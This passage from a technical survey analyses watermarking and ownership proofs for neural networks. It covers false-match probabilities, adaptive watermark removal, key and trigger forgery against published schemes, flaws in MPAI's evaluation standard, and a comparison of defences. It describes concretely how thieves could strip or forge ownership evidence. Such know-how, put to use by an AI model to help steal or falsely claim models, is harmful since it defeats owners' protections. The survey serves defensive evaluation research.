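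| Required matches | Errors allowed | Average number of attempts | Time at a billion attempts per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 of 64 | 13 | 1.1 × 10⁶ | 0.001 seconds |
| 61 of 64 | 3 | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | 4.9 days |
| 226 of 256 | 30 | 8.9 × 10³⁷ | 3 × 10²¹ years |
| 227 of 256 | 29 | 6.7 × 10³⁸ | 2 × 10²² years |

The speed is an assumption, and each attempt takes longer if the forger has to filter weights or run the model. A determined attacker could still search the 64-bit hash.

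The search becomes much shorter if the thief can also change the model. Suppose they can flip three of its bits without losing accuracy. The hash then only has to be within six bits, twice the permitted number of errors, as with FedSOV. There are 83,278,001 such strings, and at the same speed the search takes less than four minutes.

### Correcting for many keys

If a claimant has m keys, the chance that at least one matches by accident is

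1 − (1 − p)ᵐ ≤ mp.

The bound mp holds even if the keys are related, as long as each has at most a chance p of passing. To keep the total chance within a limit α, the judge needs a threshold for which p is at most α/m.

Riaño and colleagues' rule for SpikeGPT requires a key to match 51 of 64 bits, which makes p about 9.4 × 10⁻⁷. If a claimant registers 10,000 keys, the judge must require 57 bits to keep the same protection as for a single key. Genuine keys matched 59.4 bits on average, so an honest owner would typically have only about 2.4 bits to lose to damage. A longer watermark would be a better solution than raising the threshold.

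A registry that searched for stolen models would need to account for the number of comparisons it made. Checking 10,000 keys against 1,000 models takes ten million comparisons, and the 51-bit rule would produce about nine false matches. Requiring 61 matching bits would reduce the expected number to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. The registry would also need to count the choices open to a claimant. One who can choose among 20 layers and eight settings for the number of filtering rounds after seeing the model gets 160 attempts with each key.

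Experiments can confirm only fairly high error rates. If N random keys all fail, the true rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, because (1 − 3/N)ᴺ is about 5%. To confirm a rate below one in a million, Riaño and colleagues would have needed about three million keys instead of 30,000. No experiment could be large enough to confirm the rate for NeuralMark's threshold, so the evidence has to come from the proof and from tests of its assumptions.

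### Forgery after removal

Lee and colleagues attacked 55 models, one for each combination of eleven trigger-set watermarks and five image datasets. The attacker had the weights and half of the test images, but none of the training data. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 5 points of accuracy.

The evaluation used six known attacks on eleven schemes: retraining, pruning, training a copy on the model's answers, detecting and blocking the owner's queries, adding a second trigger set, and fitting forged triggers. Ten of the schemes had originally been tested against at most three of these. Only four had undergone a forgery test, and three of those four schemes came from the same paper. At least five schemes failed against kinds of attack that their designers had tested, apparently with weaker settings.

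Lee and colleagues then adapted the removal attacks to each watermark. The attacker trains a network to produce pictures that resemble the scheme's triggers and make the stolen model give a chosen label. The attacker then retrains the model to give these pictures other labels, which should also stop it from giving the real triggers their assigned labels. In one scheme, the triggers are pictures from an unrelated category, all assigned the same label. On CIFAR-10, the model still gave that label to 99.1% of the triggers after ordinary retraining, but to only 17.3% after the adaptive version.

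Adaptation does not always help the attacker. For a scheme that adds content to ordinary pictures, standard retraining on traffic signs left 0.4% of the triggers working, while adaptive retraining left 54.0%. In this case, the generated pictures were poor imitations of the real triggers. An evaluator should therefore run both attacks and report the more successful one.

The forgery tests used copies trained on the stolen models' outputs. With Adi's watermark on CIFAR-10, the owner's triggers worked on the copy in 24% of cases and the forged ones in 100%. The forged triggers outperformed the owner's by at least 20 percentage points on 23 copies, all from the three datasets with the fewest classes. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, copying the model reduced its accuracy too much. Forging was still easy on the CIFAR-100 copies, where the forged triggers worked in at least 94% of cases for nine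 of the eleven schemes. A thief who only wants a deadlock could leave the owner's watermark in place and fit triggers to the original model, with no loss of accuracy.

Lee and colleagues see no point in testing forgery that leaves the original watermark in place, because they expect the judge to ask both sides for an unmarked model. That rule can fail, so evaluators should test forgery both with and without removal of that watermark.

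The forged triggers never worked on the CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet copies made from Fan's scheme, and Lee and colleagues do not explain why. The attack may have had unsuitable settings, since nothing in the scheme restricts which trigger images a claimant may present. Lee and colleagues' summary also counts a removal as successful if fewer than 80% of the owner's triggers survive. The owner would still win some of these cases under the 29% threshold that Liu and colleagues calculated for Adi's scheme on CIFAR-10.

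### A standard without a forgery test

Moving Picture, Audio and Data Coding by Artificial Intelligence (MPAI), a non-profit standards organization, has written specifications for evaluating model watermarks. The engineering association IEEE adopted the first version as standard 3304-2023 (IEEE, 2023).

MPAI's later *Neural Network Traceability* (2025) sets out a procedure for testing robustness. The tester takes M unmarked networks and embeds D different watermarks in each, which gives M × (D + 1) networks including the originals. The tester then modifies them all and counts missed watermarks, false alarms and wrong symbols. The modifications include adding noise, pruning, retraining, copying the network from its answers, and overwriting with two to four additional watermarks.

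MPAI's tests never include an attacker who fits a key to an unchanged network. MPAI also assumes that a method's performance does not depend on the particular secret key. This is reasonable for honest random keys, but a forger looks for keys that break the assumption.

The reported false-alarm rate is also too low. If the tester checks each network once, false alarms can occur only in the M unmarked networks, but the formula divides by all M × (D + 1) networks. With ten unmarked networks and nine watermarks, five false alarms would give a reported rate of 5%, although the rate among unmarked networks would be 50%.

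MPAI (2026) evaluates three methods: Uchida's, Adi's, and one called No-Constraint Traceability. The specification lists ambiguity as a possible result of an attack, but it excludes cryptographic tools from its scope and includes no forgery test in its robustness evaluations. Key fitting works against the first two methods. The third can also serve as a fingerprint. Its secret key is then a list of positions in the network, and the evidence is the weights at those positions. Anyone with a copy of the model can choose other positions, record the weights there and get a perfect match.

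The third method's detection threshold is also far too lenient for a dispute. It accepts any correlation significant at the 5% level, which about one in twenty unrelated keys would reach. The threshold in the overwriting chart is a correlation of 0.018. With the 512 weights used in the robustness tests, about a third of unrelated keys would exceed that, so 0.018 may be a misprint.

### Common faults in published tests

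Several weaknesses recur in these tests. One is choosing the margin after seeing the forgeries, as Fan and colleagues did. Another is testing only random forgeries, which can put a limit on the success rate only of forgers who guess. The ten failed guesses in Yao and colleagues' test of NeuralMark are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. The 50 random passports in Fan and colleagues' tests would lower this limit to 6%, and the 800 that Liu, Weng and colleagues tried against Trapdoor Normalization would lower it to 0.4%.

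Many papers also treat a high match rate as proof of ownership. *ComMark* (2025), a trigger-based method, confirms ownership when the suspect model assigns enough of the test samples to a target class. Unless the judge restricts the samples, a claimant could submit ordinary pictures of that class, and any accurate classifier would pass. *ComMark* repeats its experiments with five random seeds, which reduces the influence of luck in training but doesn't prevent a claimant from choosing samples dishonestly.

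Most of the forgery tests use small image classifiers. *ComMark* uses ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. Yao and colleagues embedded watermarks in 13 architectures but tested forgery only on ResNet-18. Wang embedded messages in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 but studied their removal in detail on a CIFAR-10 model. SpikeGPT, with 215 million parameters, is much larger than the classifiers but still small for a language model. Lee and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100 show that even increasing the number of classes can change the outcome.

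The designers of a scheme usually run its forgery tests themselves, and other teams don't always get the same results. Cui and colleagues, for instance, recovered far less of a Trapdoor Normalization signature after retraining than its designers had. When Lee and colleagues used the original code for Fan's scheme with different trigger images, only 82% of the triggers worked on CIFAR-10 before any attack.

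Sharing evidence for replication can expose the secrets that protect a model. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of protections for images and models, notes that a neutral party must be able to reproduce the evidence without leaking keys or triggers that others could reuse. Researchers can publish watermarked test models with disposable keys, so that other teams can attack them without putting a real product at risk.

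### The defences side by side

The table compares the six kinds of defence. The last column lists the attackers that researchers tested each one against, whether or not the defence held.

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open | Attackers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passports | Random passports | Substitute scale and bias factors; passports calculated from the customers' factors; leaked-passport attacks | All five levels: random, reverse-engineered, insider, leaked passport and substitute factors |
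| Hashed passports, including *CHIP* | Altered copies of a leaked passport; passports fitted to fixed weights, if the judge controls the small network and public key | Changing the weights to carry the hash of a new passport | Random and leaked passports; retraining with 10% of the data |
| Keyed placement (NeuralMark) | Ordinary key fitting; erasure by moderate overwriting | A second watermark beside the owner's; reordered channels; keys that exploit the filter | Ten random watermarks; overwriting with all the training data |
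| Bound triggers | Triggers chosen to suit the model's answers, if the judge requires enough matches | Training the model to learn new triggers; repeated attempts when the threshold is low | Guessed keys for iSeal; false accusers against six schemes without a strict hash chain |
| Prior registration | Evidence fitted after release | Owners who never registered; false accusers with an earlier date; claimants with many keys | Fitted keys and 30,000 random keys for MeMark; false accusers, who succeeded despite the timestamps |
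| Zero-knowledge proofs | Observers who copy the secret or reuse the proof, if it names the claimant | Invented evidence without a prior commitment; a second watermark | Honest provers for ZKROWNN; random noise, further training and pruning for FedSOV |
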